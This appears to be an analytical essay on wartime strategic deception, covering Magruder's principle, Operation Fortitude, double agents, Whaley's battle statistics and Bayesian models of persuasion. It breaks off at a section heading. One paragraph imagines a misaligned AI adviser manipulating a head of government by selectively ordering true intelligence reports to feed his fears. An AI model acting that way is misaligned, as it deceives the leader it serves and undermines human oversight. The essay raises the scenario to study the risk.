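# Wartime deception that confirmed what the enemy already believed, and what it implies about AI advisers to leaders

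## What strategic deception is, and the claim that it works by confirming beliefs

Strategic deception is an organised effort to make an enemy's leaders hold a false belief and act on it in ways that harm them. People who study it commonly hold that strengthening a belief the enemy already has is easier than giving him a new one. The standard example is from 1944, when the German high command expected the main Allied invasion of France at the Pas-de-Calais, the stretch of coast nearest England. The Allies planned to land in Normandy, and according to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*, the aim of their whole deception scheme was to reinforce the Germans' belief.

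Armies now teach the claim as doctrine. It may well be true, but people often mean different things by it, and some versions are much harder to show than others.

### The vocabulary

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". In their account, deception includes two narrower activities, cover and lying. Cover means keeping a secret, and lying adds a falsehood meant to draw attention away from it. Deception also requires a reaction from the target, so someone who tells a false story that nobody believes has lied but not deceived. A deception is strategic if it affects the outcome of a war or campaign, and tactical if it affects only a battle or small engagement.

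The target is the leader, staff or intelligence service whose belief the deceiver wants to shape. American doctrine uses the word more narrowly. In the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), the target is the person with authority to make the decision the deceiver wants, and the enemy's intelligence services are only a route to him. The narrower usage makes sense because convincing an analyst achieves nothing if his superiors never see his report or ignore it.

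A preconception is what the target expected before the deceiver sent anything. The timing matters because a belief that a staff formed after months of planted reports can look just like a preconception in the documents of the final week.

Deceivers reach their target through whatever sources he consults. Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) lists public statements by officials, leaks to journalists, double agents, and false signals fed to technical sensors. A double agent appears to spy for one side while the other side controls what he reports. One double agent, whom the British called Garbo, told his German contact on 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, that the main landing was still to come in the Pas-de-Calais. Thames & Hudson's *Garbo* reproduces the message.

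Such agents very often reported where troops were. Every army's intelligence staff keeps an order of battle for its enemy, which is a list of the enemy's units with their strength and location. A notional force is a unit that exists only in the deceiver's story. For the 1944 Normandy landings, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton. English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* recounts that they built dummy landing craft for it out of scaffolding tube, wood, canvas and empty barrels. Once an enemy staff has added such a force to its order of battle, it can falsely conclude without further help that any divisions not landed in Normandy must be waiting to land somewhere else.

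The last term is Ultra, the Allied intelligence from decrypted German signals. With it, the deceivers could see what German commanders made of a story and then extend, alter or drop it. Daniel and colleagues report that John Bevan, who controlled British deception, gave Ultra full credit for letting his staff sustain their more complicated stories. Ultra is also one reason why so much of the evidence on this subject comes from the Second World War, because it left a rare contemporary record of what the target thought.

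### Magruder's principle

The claim that deception works by confirming existing beliefs is called Magruder's principle, a name that comes from a 1981 CIA research paper, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*. The U.S. Army adopted the paper's maxims in an old field manual, *FM 90-2*. According to the manual, it is generally easier to make an enemy "maintain a pre-existing belief" than to change his mind with invented evidence. The practical advice is to look first for ways to exploit what the enemy already thinks.

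This is a hedged comparison. It could be true even if deceivers sometimes change a target's mind and attempts to confirm a belief sometimes fail. Heuer makes a stronger claim, that it is "far easier" to reinforce beliefs than to change them, and adds that deceptions which follow this principle seldom fail. A long list of successful confirming deceptions would support the second claim, but supporting the first also requires knowing how attempts to change beliefs turned out, and what each kind of deception required of the deceiver.

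The name comes from an American Civil War story retold by Ronald Lewin, a historian of Ultra. At the Battle of Gaines's Mill, outside Richmond, on 27 June 1862, General George McClellan's Union army lay on both sides of the Chickahominy River. Robert E. Lee wanted to attack the smaller Union wing on the north side with most of his Confederates. That left General John Magruder to hold the south side with 27,000 men against 69,000, according to History of War's *Battle of Gaines’s Mill, 27 June 1862*. Magruder had delayed McClellan earlier in the campaign with theatrical displays of strength, and he now staged them again. McClellan was receptive because he thought the Confederates outnumbered him, when, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Seven Days’ Battles*, he outnumbered them.

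Magruder's claim to the honour is doubtful. The plan was Lee's, and Magruder's display was a smaller part of it than the assault by between 55,000 and 60,000 men. Well before that day, McClellan already believed that the enemy outnumbered him. The display also did not cause the retreat that followed. The National Park Service's *The Battle of Gaines' Mill* attributes McClellan's decision to shift his base south to the James River to his awareness that another column, under "Stonewall" Jackson, was approaching. Magruder can still be credited with McClellan's keeping most of his 69,000 men idle while Lee attacked the others. That may have mattered a good deal, but it is a smaller achievement than the legend. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual omits Gaines's Mill and links the name to McClellan's advance on Richmond in general.

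The better support for the principle comes from psychology. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Jervis (1968) first hypothesised that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, so that "actors tend to perceive what they expect". He added that a theory influences a person's reading of the evidence more strongly when the evidence is ambiguous and when the person is confident of the theory. Both conditions are common in war. In one of the experiments he drew on, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People took longer to recognise the reversed cards than the normal ones, and might at first mistake a black diamond for an ordinary card.

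Jervis saw some sense in this, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory. A leader who revised his theory at every stray report would do badly, especially since an enemy may have planted the report. On Jervis's account, Churchill and Chamberlain both fitted ambiguous news about Hitler to what they already thought, but Churchill had the better theory. If Jervis is right, deceivers exploit a habit that competent people cannot simply give up.

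But Jervis's hypothesis is about perception, and a deceiver is after more than that.

### Belief, decision and outcome

Daniel and colleagues divide the deceiver's purpose into three goals: to condition the target's beliefs, to influence his actions, and to benefit from those actions. They complain that deceptions often get credit for success after achieving only the first. Popular accounts run the three together, usually by describing the ruse and then the victory. It is better to ask separately whether the target believed the story, whether that belief changed a decision, and whether the decision changed the outcome, because any one of these steps can fail while the others look sound.

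The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* gives military planners a similar scheme. For each deceptive event, they ask whether the target will see it, what he will think, and what he will do. Seeing and thinking belong to the first link, and doing belongs to the second. The U.S. Army likewise tells its planners that a plan must not only make the target believe something but also lead him to a specific decision to act or not to act.

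To establish the first link, a historian needs the target's own words, in intelligence assessments, signals or minutes of meetings, from both before and during the deception. Suppose a staff expected a landing at one place in January and still expected it in June. The June document would show that the staff was wrong, but not what the deceiver contributed to the mistake. Daniel and colleagues write that "one cannot know for sure" whether the target would have held to his false expectation without the deceiver's help.

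This is awkward for Magruder's principle, because the deceptions it recommends are the ones whose effect is hardest to detect. When a deceiver plants a new belief, the change is visible, because the target did not hold the belief in March and did in May. Confirming an old belief produces no such change, but it can stop the target from changing his mind when contrary evidence arrives. The place to look for its effect is therefore a moment when the target had good reason to change his mind, received a deceptive message, and kept his belief. Such moments exist, though they are fewer than the famous deceptions.

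Evidence for the second link has to include dated orders and some record of why the commander gave them. A decision that suits the deceiver is weak evidence that he caused it. Before D-Day the Allies also pretended to threaten Norway. Ultra showed no large movement of German troops out of the country, and the deceivers in London took this as proof that their plan was working. FM 90-2 calls that assessment completely wrong. Hitler kept his forces in Norway because he thought of it as his "zone of destiny", and he needed no encouragement from the British. Ultra gave the deceivers superb feedback on where the troops were, but it didn't show them why the troops stayed. Even with the archives open, the reasons for a decision are often missing, and Daniel and colleagues think it is usually impossible to determine how much a deception contributed to it.

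The evidence for the third link is military. If a false belief kept some divisions away from the fighting, historians have to work out how soon those divisions could have arrived, in what condition, and what they would have faced. They also have to weigh the deception against the numbers of troops, their morale, their weapons and the quality of their generals, and then estimate how the battle would have gone without it. R. F. Hesketh, who helped carry out the deception for Normandy and later wrote a report on it, compared deceivers to Aesop's fly, which sat on the axle of a chariot and took credit for the dust. He wrote that deceivers who see their aims fulfilled will always want to claim the result, even when "the motive force lay in another quarter".

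### Expectations, fears and hopes

The word "belief" in Magruder's principle covers expectations, fears and hopes, and a deceiver may work on any of them. An expectation is what the target thinks likely, a fear is about what he most wants to avoid, and a hope is about what he most wants to be true. These can overlap, as when McClellan both expected and feared a larger Confederate army, but a commander may also fear a landing that he considers improbable.

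Jervis thinks that when expectation and desire conflict, people usually interpret evidence according to what they expect. Writing in 1968, he gave the example of American leaders who would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but who read ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite because that was what they expected. He suspected that many supposed cases of wishful thinking really came from a mistaken theory. Hope does seem to matter sometimes. Daniel and colleagues cite Roberta Wohlstetter's example of the United States accepting India's assurances that its nuclear research was peaceful, which allowed nuclear sales to continue until India exploded a device. But an American official might have sincerely expected the assurances to hold, so expectation could also explain this case.

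Fear works differently because it can make a person act on a threat he is not convinced is real. Suppose a commander thinks losing a province would be ten times as bad as having to garrison it, and that a garrison would save it. He should send the garrison if he thinks the chance of an attack is above one in ten. A deceiver who wants to tie down those troops only has to keep the commander's estimate above that level, even if an attack still seems unlikely. Daniel and colleagues make the related point that a target must attend even to possibilities he suspects are false, if they are plausible and would matter to him. They mention that the Allies repeatedly played on Hitler's known fear of an invasion of the Balkans.

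Jervis remarked that people are especially sensitive to evidence of grave danger if they think they can do something about it. He made this point in a single sentence, without a supporting case or experiment. The conjecture is reasonable, but it does not follow from his first hypothesis, and evidence that deceivers do well by confirming expectations does not necessarily show that they do well by feeding fears.

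That gap matters for AI advisers to leaders. Suppose a head of government relies on an AI system to summarise intelligence and advise on it, and the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Could it feed the leader's existing fears to move him to a decision he would otherwise have rejected? It might not need to invent anything, because it could choose which true reports to show him first. Magruder's principle suggests that this would be easier than persuading him of a new threat. But most of the evidence for the principle comes from deceivers outside the target's government, who had to guess what he was thinking or infer it from decrypted messages. An adviser hears the leader's reactions at once and already has his trust. The closest wartime counterpart is probably a double agent such as Garbo, although he did not brief Hitler directly.

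## Theory: why confirming a belief should cost less than creating one

### Heuer's psychological argument

Heuer bases his case for Magruder's principle on a problem that intelligence analysts often face. They have to judge a situation when they know least about it. The first reports are few and vague, and their superiors want an answer within two or three days, so analysts can answer only by relying on what they already assume about how such events go.

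First impressions form quickly and then resist change. Heuer cites a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter, in which people who had first seen something blurred were worse at recognising it even after they got a clearer view. An analyst who has followed a crisis from the beginning may therefore judge it less well than a minister who first looks at it late, with better information. As Jervis proposed, the analyst interprets ambiguous evidence through his expectations. The evidence also reaches him in small pieces, so no single report is enough to change his mind, and he seldom reviews them all together. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, American analysts by their own account judged each day's reports by hastily comparing them with the previous day's. Once an analyst has put his view in writing, he and his office also have a stake in defending it.

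If targets fit contrary evidence into their beliefs this easily, a deception can survive some leaks. Heuer's most extreme example is a British attempt to expose one of their own double agents to the Germans, in the hope that the others would look more genuine by comparison. The Germans went on trusting the man however blatantly he behaved. Impressions can persist even after the evidence for them is discredited. In another experiment Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received scores unrelated to their answers. Even after the experimenters told them this, they went on judging their ability by those scores. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports might still influence an enemy who has learned that the agent is under hostile control. This is a guess based on laboratory results, but a reasonable one, because an analyst can still tell himself that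 a particular report was true.

Confirming a belief also leaves more room for mistakes than creating one. Planners have discussed the deception at length, so they tend to overestimate how clear their signals will be to someone who hasn't. A target who already believes the story can miss half the clues without much harm to the plan, but those same clues may be critical if the plan depends on changing his mind.

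When a deceiver has no choice but to create a new belief, Heuer advises starting with strong, obvious evidence, so that the target has to take the new possibility seriously, and following it quickly with supporting reports. He thinks it a mistake to start with small hints and save the dramatic evidence for last, because the target will probably have ignored, misread or forgotten the hints by then. Daniel and colleagues also recommend concentrating the evidence, and they add advice about timing from the psychologists Janis and Mann. People are most open to unwelcome information when they have an important decision to make and think they have enough time to make it. They follow their predispositions when no decision is pending, and look for support for what they already think when they are in a great hurry.

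Heuer also writes that people judge an event more probable when they can easily imagine it, so he expects staff whose job is to watch for an attack to overestimate the chance of one. They should be hard to persuade that nothing is happening, and presumably easier to alarm.

Nearly all of Heuer's evidence comes from experimental psychology. He admits that it is hard to show that any particular historical misjudgment came mainly from these tendencies. Experienced analysts in his training courses recognised them in their own work, and he repeated several of the experiments informally in class. This evidence makes the mechanism believable, but it doesn't measure how much easier the mechanism makes a deceiver's work.

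### The same conclusion for a rational target

Confirming a belief would be easier than creating one even if the target had none of these weaknesses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, is simplest to use with odds. A probability of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. To revise the odds, one multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new report would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

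Suppose a deceiver wants his target to be 90% sure of something, which means odds of 9 to 1. If the target starts at 70%, the evidence has to multiply his odds by about 3.9, which takes two independent reports that each double them. If he starts at 5%, his odds are 1 to 19 and the evidence has to multiply them by 171, which takes eight such reports.

The gap exists even if the target is rational, and Heuer's biases would widen it. If a stubborn target multiplied his odds by only 1.5 for each unwelcome report that ought to double them, the deceiver would need thirteen reports instead of eight.

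The comparison makes Magruder's principle look a little stronger than it is, because the first target started closer to the belief the deceiver wanted. If he acts on any belief above 50%, he was already doing what the deceiver wanted, and the two extra reports did not change what he did. They become valuable if the truth leaks. If a genuine leak ought to divide his odds by four, it alone would take him from 70% to about 37%, and he would change his plans. With the two deceptive reports as well, he ends up back at 70%. The target who started at 5% needs five reports to pass 50%, and two more to stay there after the same leak.

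Reports also have to look independent. Eight agents who seem to be repeating one rumour are little more convincing than one, so the deceiver has to give each of them a different, believable way of having found out. A rational target who hears something very unlikely should also wonder whether the source is reliable.

### How far persuasion can go when the target knows the game

So far we have assumed that the target takes each report at face value. A target who knows that somebody chose the evidence to influence him should be harder to persuade. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much the sender can still gain by persuading him.

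Their example is a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must by law report the full result. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then raises the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt to 50%, so she convicts. This happens 60% of the time, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

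He cannot do better than that, because a rational judge's later beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her starting belief. If she starts at 30% and ends at either 50% or zero, she can end at 50% in at most 60% of cases. In general, the limit is the starting probability divided by the probability at which the receiver acts.

A military deceiver cares most about the cases in which the threat is absent, since those are the ones in which he is lying. The limit there is lower:

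| Starting belief in the threat | Target acts at | Most often he will act, overall | Most often he will act when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% | about 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | about 43% |
| 40% | 50% | 80% | about 67% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | about 47% |

The first and third rows strongly support Magruder's principle. A deceiver can almost never get a fully rational target to act on an idea he finds far-fetched, but can often get him to act on one he already half believes. The last row applies the same formula to the fearful commander who would garrison a province if he thought the chance of attack was 10%. Even if he initially puts that chance at only 5%, a deceiver could get him to act half the time.

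These limits are upper bounds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender does at least as well in their model as he would under any other rules of communication with a rational receiver. But in the model the receiver knows how the sender produces his evidence, and the Germans did not know how Garbo produced his. They took him for an honest spy, who would be much more likely to report preparations for a landing if they were real, but he would report them whenever the British wanted him to. A perfectly logical German officer would then have revised his odds correctly from a false premise, and his beliefs would not have had to average out to their starting point. With enough reports from sources like this, the deceiver can take a target from 5% to 90% every time. He still needs more reports than if the target had started at 70%, and each report is another chance for the target to notice something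 wrong with the source.

### Lying to an enemy who expects lies

An enemy's messages about his own plans ought to be worthless unless they come from a trusted source. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), Crawford started from the Normandy landings to ask why such lies ever work. In his simplified version, the Allies first send a message about where they will attack, and they face no penalty for lying. They then attack either Calais or Normandy, and the Germans defend one of the two. The Allies win if they attack the undefended place, and they gain more by winning at Calais. In a later lecture, *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), Crawford treats the fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary as that message and concedes that the real history was much more complex.

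If the message told the Germans anything useful about the real target, they would use it to defend themselves better. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the Allies would do better to send a message with no information in it. If both sides are fully rational, then, the Germans ignore the message and both sides act as though nobody had sent one.

Yet deceptions do succeed, so Crawford lets some players follow rules of thumb. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes what he hears. A slightly cleverer sender lies because he expects the receiver to believe him, and a slightly cleverer receiver assumes a lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests. Others reason a step or two further. The remaining players are sophisticated. They know how common each kind of opponent is and respond accordingly.

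If sophisticated players are common on both sides, the messages again make no difference. If they are rare, a sophisticated Allied planner sends whatever message will fool the most common kind of German, then attacks Normandy, the less valuable target. He may also fool a sophisticated German, who uses the message to judge which kind of opponent he faces. Because most opponents are not sophisticated, the German's best response can leave him open to the few who are.

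The model predicts a feint towards Calais, where the Germans also expected the landing. That looks like Magruder's principle, but the result follows from the two sides' incentives and doesn't require anyone to cling to a preconception. Crawford doesn't compare the cost of confirming a belief with the cost of changing one. His work is more useful as a warning that the deceiver has to know how the target interprets an enemy's messages. In an episode he takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. The fleeing Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road, and is caught.

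Experiments suggest that people believe interested parties more than they should. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in which a sender saw a number from one to five and sent a message about it to a receiver, who did best by choosing the true number. In one version the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number two higher than the truth. Their interests were so far apart that fully rational receivers would have ignored the messages and always chosen three. The senders exaggerated, but their messages still varied with the truth, and the receivers relied on the messages too much.

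These are single encounters, but a double agent has months or years to earn trust. In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, which Crawford also describes, the receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy does too until a lie is worth sacrificing his reputation for. Until then, the receiver cannot use the sender's record to tell which he is. Deceivers seem to have worked similarly, since Daniel and colleagues report one expert's estimate that a deception story should be 80 to 90 percent true.

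### Misleading the target or confusing him

A deceiver may not need his target to believe any particular falsehood. Daniel and colleagues distinguish two types of deception. Misleading deception, or M-type, makes the target more certain of one false possibility. Ambiguity-increasing deception, or A-type, makes him less sure of the truth by adding possibilities. The wartime story about the Pas-de-Calais was mainly M-type. In 1943, the Allies used A-type deception to try to obscure their invasion of Sicily, threatening several other places in the Mediterranean and twice postponing the fake invasions.

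A simple game shows how much each type of deception helps an attacker. He chooses between two equally valuable sites, and the defender can guard only one. If both choose at random, the attacker finds his site undefended half the time. If he persuades the defender that a third site is also in danger, the defender guards each site a third of the time, and the attacker's chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If he instead convinces the defender that he will attack one of the original sites and then attacks the other, he is certain to get through.

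So misleading deception offers more, but whether it is the better choice depends on what happens when it fails. If failure leaves the defender as uncertain as before, the attacker should prefer it to the third site whenever its chance of success is better than one in three. If failure means that the defender sees through the trick and guards the right place, that chance must be better than two in three. Daniel and colleagues think that failed misleading deceptions usually turn into ambiguity-increasing ones, as the target resists or puts off the choice the deceiver wants. This is the milder kind of failure, so it favours trying to mislead. They also note that prudent commanders seldom stake everything on one possibility. They estimate that just before D-Day the Germans were perhaps three-quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete conviction.

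Ambiguity has advantages that the game doesn't include. A confused defender may wait for more information while the attacker prepares, or he may spread his forces thinly across all the sites.

The CIA paper that named Magruder's principle reported no known data comparing how well the two types work, so the choice between them has to rest largely on reasoning like this. When a target is already committed to a false belief, misleading deception seems clearly better. Suggesting other possibilities would only loosen his belief, and might lead him to put some troops where the attack is really coming.

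The case is different when the enemy already believes the truth. Suppose he is 90% sure of the real site. To lower that to 10%, the deceiver has to divide the enemy's odds on the site by 81, which takes seven reports that each halve them. To lower it to one in three, he has to divide them by only 18, which takes five. Confusing the enemy therefore takes fewer reports than convincing him of a false site, and a place he already fears is a good candidate for the extra threat.

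## Counts of battles: how often deception followed the enemy's expectations

If confirming a belief is easier than creating one, deceptions that fit the enemy's expectations should fail less often than those that don't. A few researchers have tried to check this by counting battles. Nearly all of them used the same collection of cases, so it matters a good deal how its compiler put it together.

### Whaley's cases

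Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, compared 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. He worked from published histories and memoirs, shortly before Britain and the United States began to open their wartime files on deception. The core of the study is 68 strategic cases, which he intended as a complete list of the period's wars, campaigns and major battles that opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. He also picked 47 tactical examples and, for comparison, 53 battles in which he had specific evidence of neither surprise nor deception.

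He defines deception as an act by which the attacker intends to mislead, whether or not it works, and surprise as the victim's failure to predict the attack, whatever the reason. Of the 67 strategic cases in his main table (he added the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia too late to include it), 49 had both deception and surprise, 11 had surprise without deception, and seven had deception without surprise. Surprise therefore followed 49 of 56 deceptions, or 88%.

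Heuer gives a higher figure from the same study, which is the one people usually quote. He says deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it. The difference probably comes from Germany's threat to invade Britain, which Whaley splits into two cases, the planning in 1940 and the hoax that followed. Whaley thought both deceptions succeeded, but there was no invasion to surprise anybody. Counting both as successes gives 51 of 56, or 91%.

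According to Heuer, 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. This figure measures how often deceivers took that approach, and they may have taken it because they already believed in something like Magruder's principle. To test the principle, we also need to know how deceivers fared when they went against the enemy's expectations.

### The CIA's comparison

By 1979 Whaley had enlarged his collection to 232 battles in 20 wars, ending in 1973. The CIA paper that gave Magruder's principle its name used this larger set to make the missing comparison:

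| | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception keyed to preconceptions | 106 | 4 | 110 | 96% |
| Deception not keyed to preconceptions | 17 | 4 | 21 | 81% |
| All deceptions | 123 | 8 | 131 | 94% |

Deceivers worked with the enemy's preconceptions in 84% of cases. They failed 4% of the time when they did so, compared with 19% when they went against expectations. That is a large difference for a planner who can choose between the two. But deceivers who went against expectations still achieved surprise about four times in five, so the table offers little support for reading Magruder's principle to mean that changing an enemy's mind is nearly hopeless.

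The principle might still hold despite this objection, because it is about how easy a deception is, and the table doesn't record how hard the deceivers worked. In the worked example from Bayes' rule, a target who started out sceptical needed eight reports instead of two. A deceiver who sends all eight will succeed as often as one who needs only two, but will have to do more work. Deceivers may also have tried to change the enemy's mind only when they had unusually good means of doing it, in which case 81% overstates how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

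The 17 successes also don't necessarily mean that 17 victims changed their minds. Whaley argues that even a deception contradicting the victim's preconceptions can make him uncertain enough to delay or scatter his response. In his 1969 figures, attackers who threatened only one place surprised the defender about the place of attack in 26 of 49 cases (53%). The share rose to 73% with two threatened places, 85% with three or four, and 100% (all seven cases) with five or more. This pattern fits his argument, though attackers who could threaten many places probably had other advantages too.

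### How strong the statistical evidence is

The CIA paper reports a chi-squared of 4.86 for its table. The test assumes that whether a deception fits the enemy's preconceptions makes no difference to whether it brings surprise. Of the 131 deceptions, 21 went against expectations and eight failed to bring surprise, so on that assumption about 1.3 of the failures should have been among the 21, but four were. Chi-squared is calculated by squaring the gap between the actual and expected numbers in each of the four cells, dividing by the expected number, and adding up the results, which gives 7.3 here. A standard correction for small tables shrinks each gap by half a case and gives the paper's 4.86. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 3% of the time.

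However, chi-squared is a poor approximation when an expected number is as low as 1.3. Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by counting all the ways of distributing eight failures among 131 deceptions. About 2% of them put four or more failures among the 21. So if the coding is right, luck doesn't explain the difference very well.

But the result depends on how a few battles are classified. Counting one of the four failures that went against expectations as a surprise raises the probability from about 2% to about 8%, while counting one of the four that fitted expectations as a surprise lowers it to about 1%. Historians could easily disagree about a single battle, especially since Whaley himself came to think that surprise is never total and never entirely absent.

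The cases are also less independent than the calculation requires. In the 1969 list, 40 of the 68 strategic cases come from the Second World War, and the German offensive of 10 May 1940 appears three times, once each for the Netherlands, Belgium and France. If the enlarged set also counts single offensives more than once, it contains fewer than 131 independent tests of the principle. Whaley avoided significance tests in 1969, noting that he had tried to make one of his lists complete and had picked the other two by hand, so none was a random sample.

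### Missing failures and hindsight

The CIA paper leaves out deceptions that never led to a battle, and acknowledges that this inflates the success rate. If an enemy ignores a false threat, as the Germans largely did in 1943 with Operation Cockade, a pretended invasion of France, there is no battle to count. Two more failures among the deceptions that fitted expectations would raise the Fisher probability to about 5%, and 21 would eliminate the difference between the two rows. The other row may also be missing failures, and adding them would widen the gap.

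Whaley's way of searching probably added to this problem. Only six of his cases were already labelled as deceptions when he came across them. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for signs of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a good way to find deceptions that historians have missed, but it finds the successful ones, because when a defender saw through a trick or didn't notice it, there was no surprise to prompt a search.

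Hindsight is a more serious worry, because somebody had to decide whether each deception exploited a preconception. Whaley maintained that he had reasoned forward from the evidence, and that hindsight told him only that the victims had been surprised. But a coder should not know even that. A commander who was surprised must have expected something other than what happened, so a coder who looks for a mistaken expectation will find one, and may be tempted to say that the deceiver exploited it. There is no such mistake to find when the defender correctly predicted the attack. This would put too many surprises in the first row of the table even if preconceptions had nothing to do with success.

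Besides the 131 deceptions, the CIA's data include eight cases with no deception, all of which ended in surprise. In these cases, "keyed to preconceptions" cannot describe a deceiver's plan, and presumably means only that the victim's own expectations misled him. The coders may sometimes have used this looser meaning for the other cases too. If so, some of the 110 deceptions may have fitted the enemy's beliefs by accident, or played no part in sustaining them.

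Later researchers have not independently checked Whaley's work. In the introduction to a 2007 reprint, he lists a 1982 analysis by Ronald Sherwin of the 93 strategic deceptions in the enlarged set and a 1985 thesis by John Van Vleet on the tactical ones, but both used his data. He adds that, as far as he knew, nobody had truly tried to replicate his work. The 1969 study, the CIA table and these two analyses should therefore count as one body of evidence, because any mistakes Whaley made would carry through all of them.

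### From surprise to decisions and casualties

Even if every battle were coded correctly, the counts would not show whether deception caused the surprise. Whaley lists three other causes: secrecy, the victim's own preconceptions, and the victim's inability to respond in time even to a threat he recognises. Whaley also counts a victim as surprised if he misjudged any one of five things, which are whether the attack would come, when, where, in what strength, and in what style. If a deceiver told a false story about the place and convinced no one, but the enemy misjudged the date, the battle would still count as deception followed by surprise.

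Whaley also tried to measure what deception gained. After he dropped the most extreme tenth of cases, the average ratio of losses was as follows:

| | Victim's casualties for each one of the attacker's |
|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 1.3 |
| Neither | 1.1 |

The differences are large, although the third row covers only five battles. They suggest that deception helps little if it fails to surprise the enemy, and that surprise helps more when combined with deception. But Whaley concedes that counts like his cannot prove cause, since generals who think of deceiving the enemy may have other qualities that help them win.

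His estimates of how many troops deception tied down are weaker. He credits Allied deception with wasting about 24 "division-years" of German strength in Norway, or roughly ten divisions for 29 months. He reaches ten by subtracting the divisions Germany needed there for internal security and basic defence, and attributing the rest to the deception. But Hitler had his own reasons for holding Norway, so some or all of those ten might have stayed anyway.

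### Captured plans

Attackers rarely keep their preparations completely secret. Whaley found that some warning reached the victim in every strategic case he studied, and he thought that at most four of the 61 strategic surprises came mainly from secrecy. Surprise therefore depends on whether the victim believes the warnings.

In ten cases, the victim obtained a set of detailed documents about the attacker's plans. Five of these sets were plants, and the victims believed all five. They included false papers that the British planted for the Turks to find before the Third Battle of Gaza in 1917, and others that they planted before invading Sicily in 1943. The other five sets were genuine, and the victims rejected four of them. The rejected plans were for the Battle of Warsaw in 1920, the German attacks on Belgium and France in 1940, and the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. By Whaley's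 account, the only genuine set that a victim accepted concerned Germany's summer offensive in Russia in 1942.

This looks like excellent evidence for Magruder's principle. A deceiver can write a false plan that matches what the enemy expects, whereas an attacker often chooses his real plan because the enemy doesn't expect it. Whaley favours an explanation of this kind, based on how credible the source seems and how plausible the contents look given the victim's preconceptions.

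But the way the documents reached the enemy could also explain this pattern. A deceiver plans the delivery carefully, while a genuine loss can seem too lucky to be true. To separate this from the effect of preconceptions, we would want cases in which a genuine plan matched the victim's expectations or a planted one contradicted them. The numbers are also very small. Belgium and France were victims of the same offensive, so it might be fairer to count four genuine leaks, of which the victims rejected three. The count also probably misses planted documents that an enemy threw away without comment.

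Heuer instead concludes that people often see deception where there is none. He suspects that such mistakes are more common than they appear, because historians prefer to study deceptions that happened and worked. His other example is from November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. The Israelis were suspicious of the evidence that contradicted what they already thought of Egypt. Knowing about deception may therefore make a target harder to correct, because it gives him a respectable reason to dismiss unwelcome news.

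### False alarms

False alarms can have a similar effect by teaching the victim to discount warnings. Whaley found them before 17 of 102 surprises, or 17%, and before only three of the 61 battles without surprise, or 5%:

| Earlier false alarms | Battles with surprise | Battles without surprise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 58 |
| One | 8 | 2 |
| Two or more | 9 | 1 |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but five in six surprises happened without a recorded false alarm, so false alarms cannot be the usual explanation. Whaley chose the battles without surprise for comparison, so it would be a mistake to combine the columns and conclude that a false alarm raises the chance of surprise to 17 in 20.

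In at least five of the 17 cases, some of the alarms were correct when the source sent them, but the attacker then postponed. Whaley found that 44% of the 162 operations with a planned date began late, and the true share may be higher, because he counted an operation as punctual when he had no information about its timing. Even without any deception, an agent who accurately reported the original date could therefore lose his credibility just before he sent the correct new one.

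A deceiver can also arrange this on purpose. Heuer suggests provoking the enemy's watch officers into several alerts when no attack is coming, so that their superiors take the next one less seriously. This makes Magruder's principle harder to test by counting, because the deceiver first creates the expectation that alarms come to nothing and later exploits it. A coder who looks at the week of the attack will find an enemy who already expected peace, and may record the deception as confirming a preconception.

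## Operation Fortitude and the expected landing at the Pas-de-Calais

Captured German papers show where German commanders expected the Allies to land before the deception began, which a count of battles cannot show. The commanders repeatedly recorded their expectations, and often their reasons, from the autumn of 1943 until the end of July 1944. The deception aimed at them was Fortitude South, the part of Operation Fortitude that threatened a landing at the Pas-de-Calais. Fortitude North threatened one in Norway.

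### What the Germans expected

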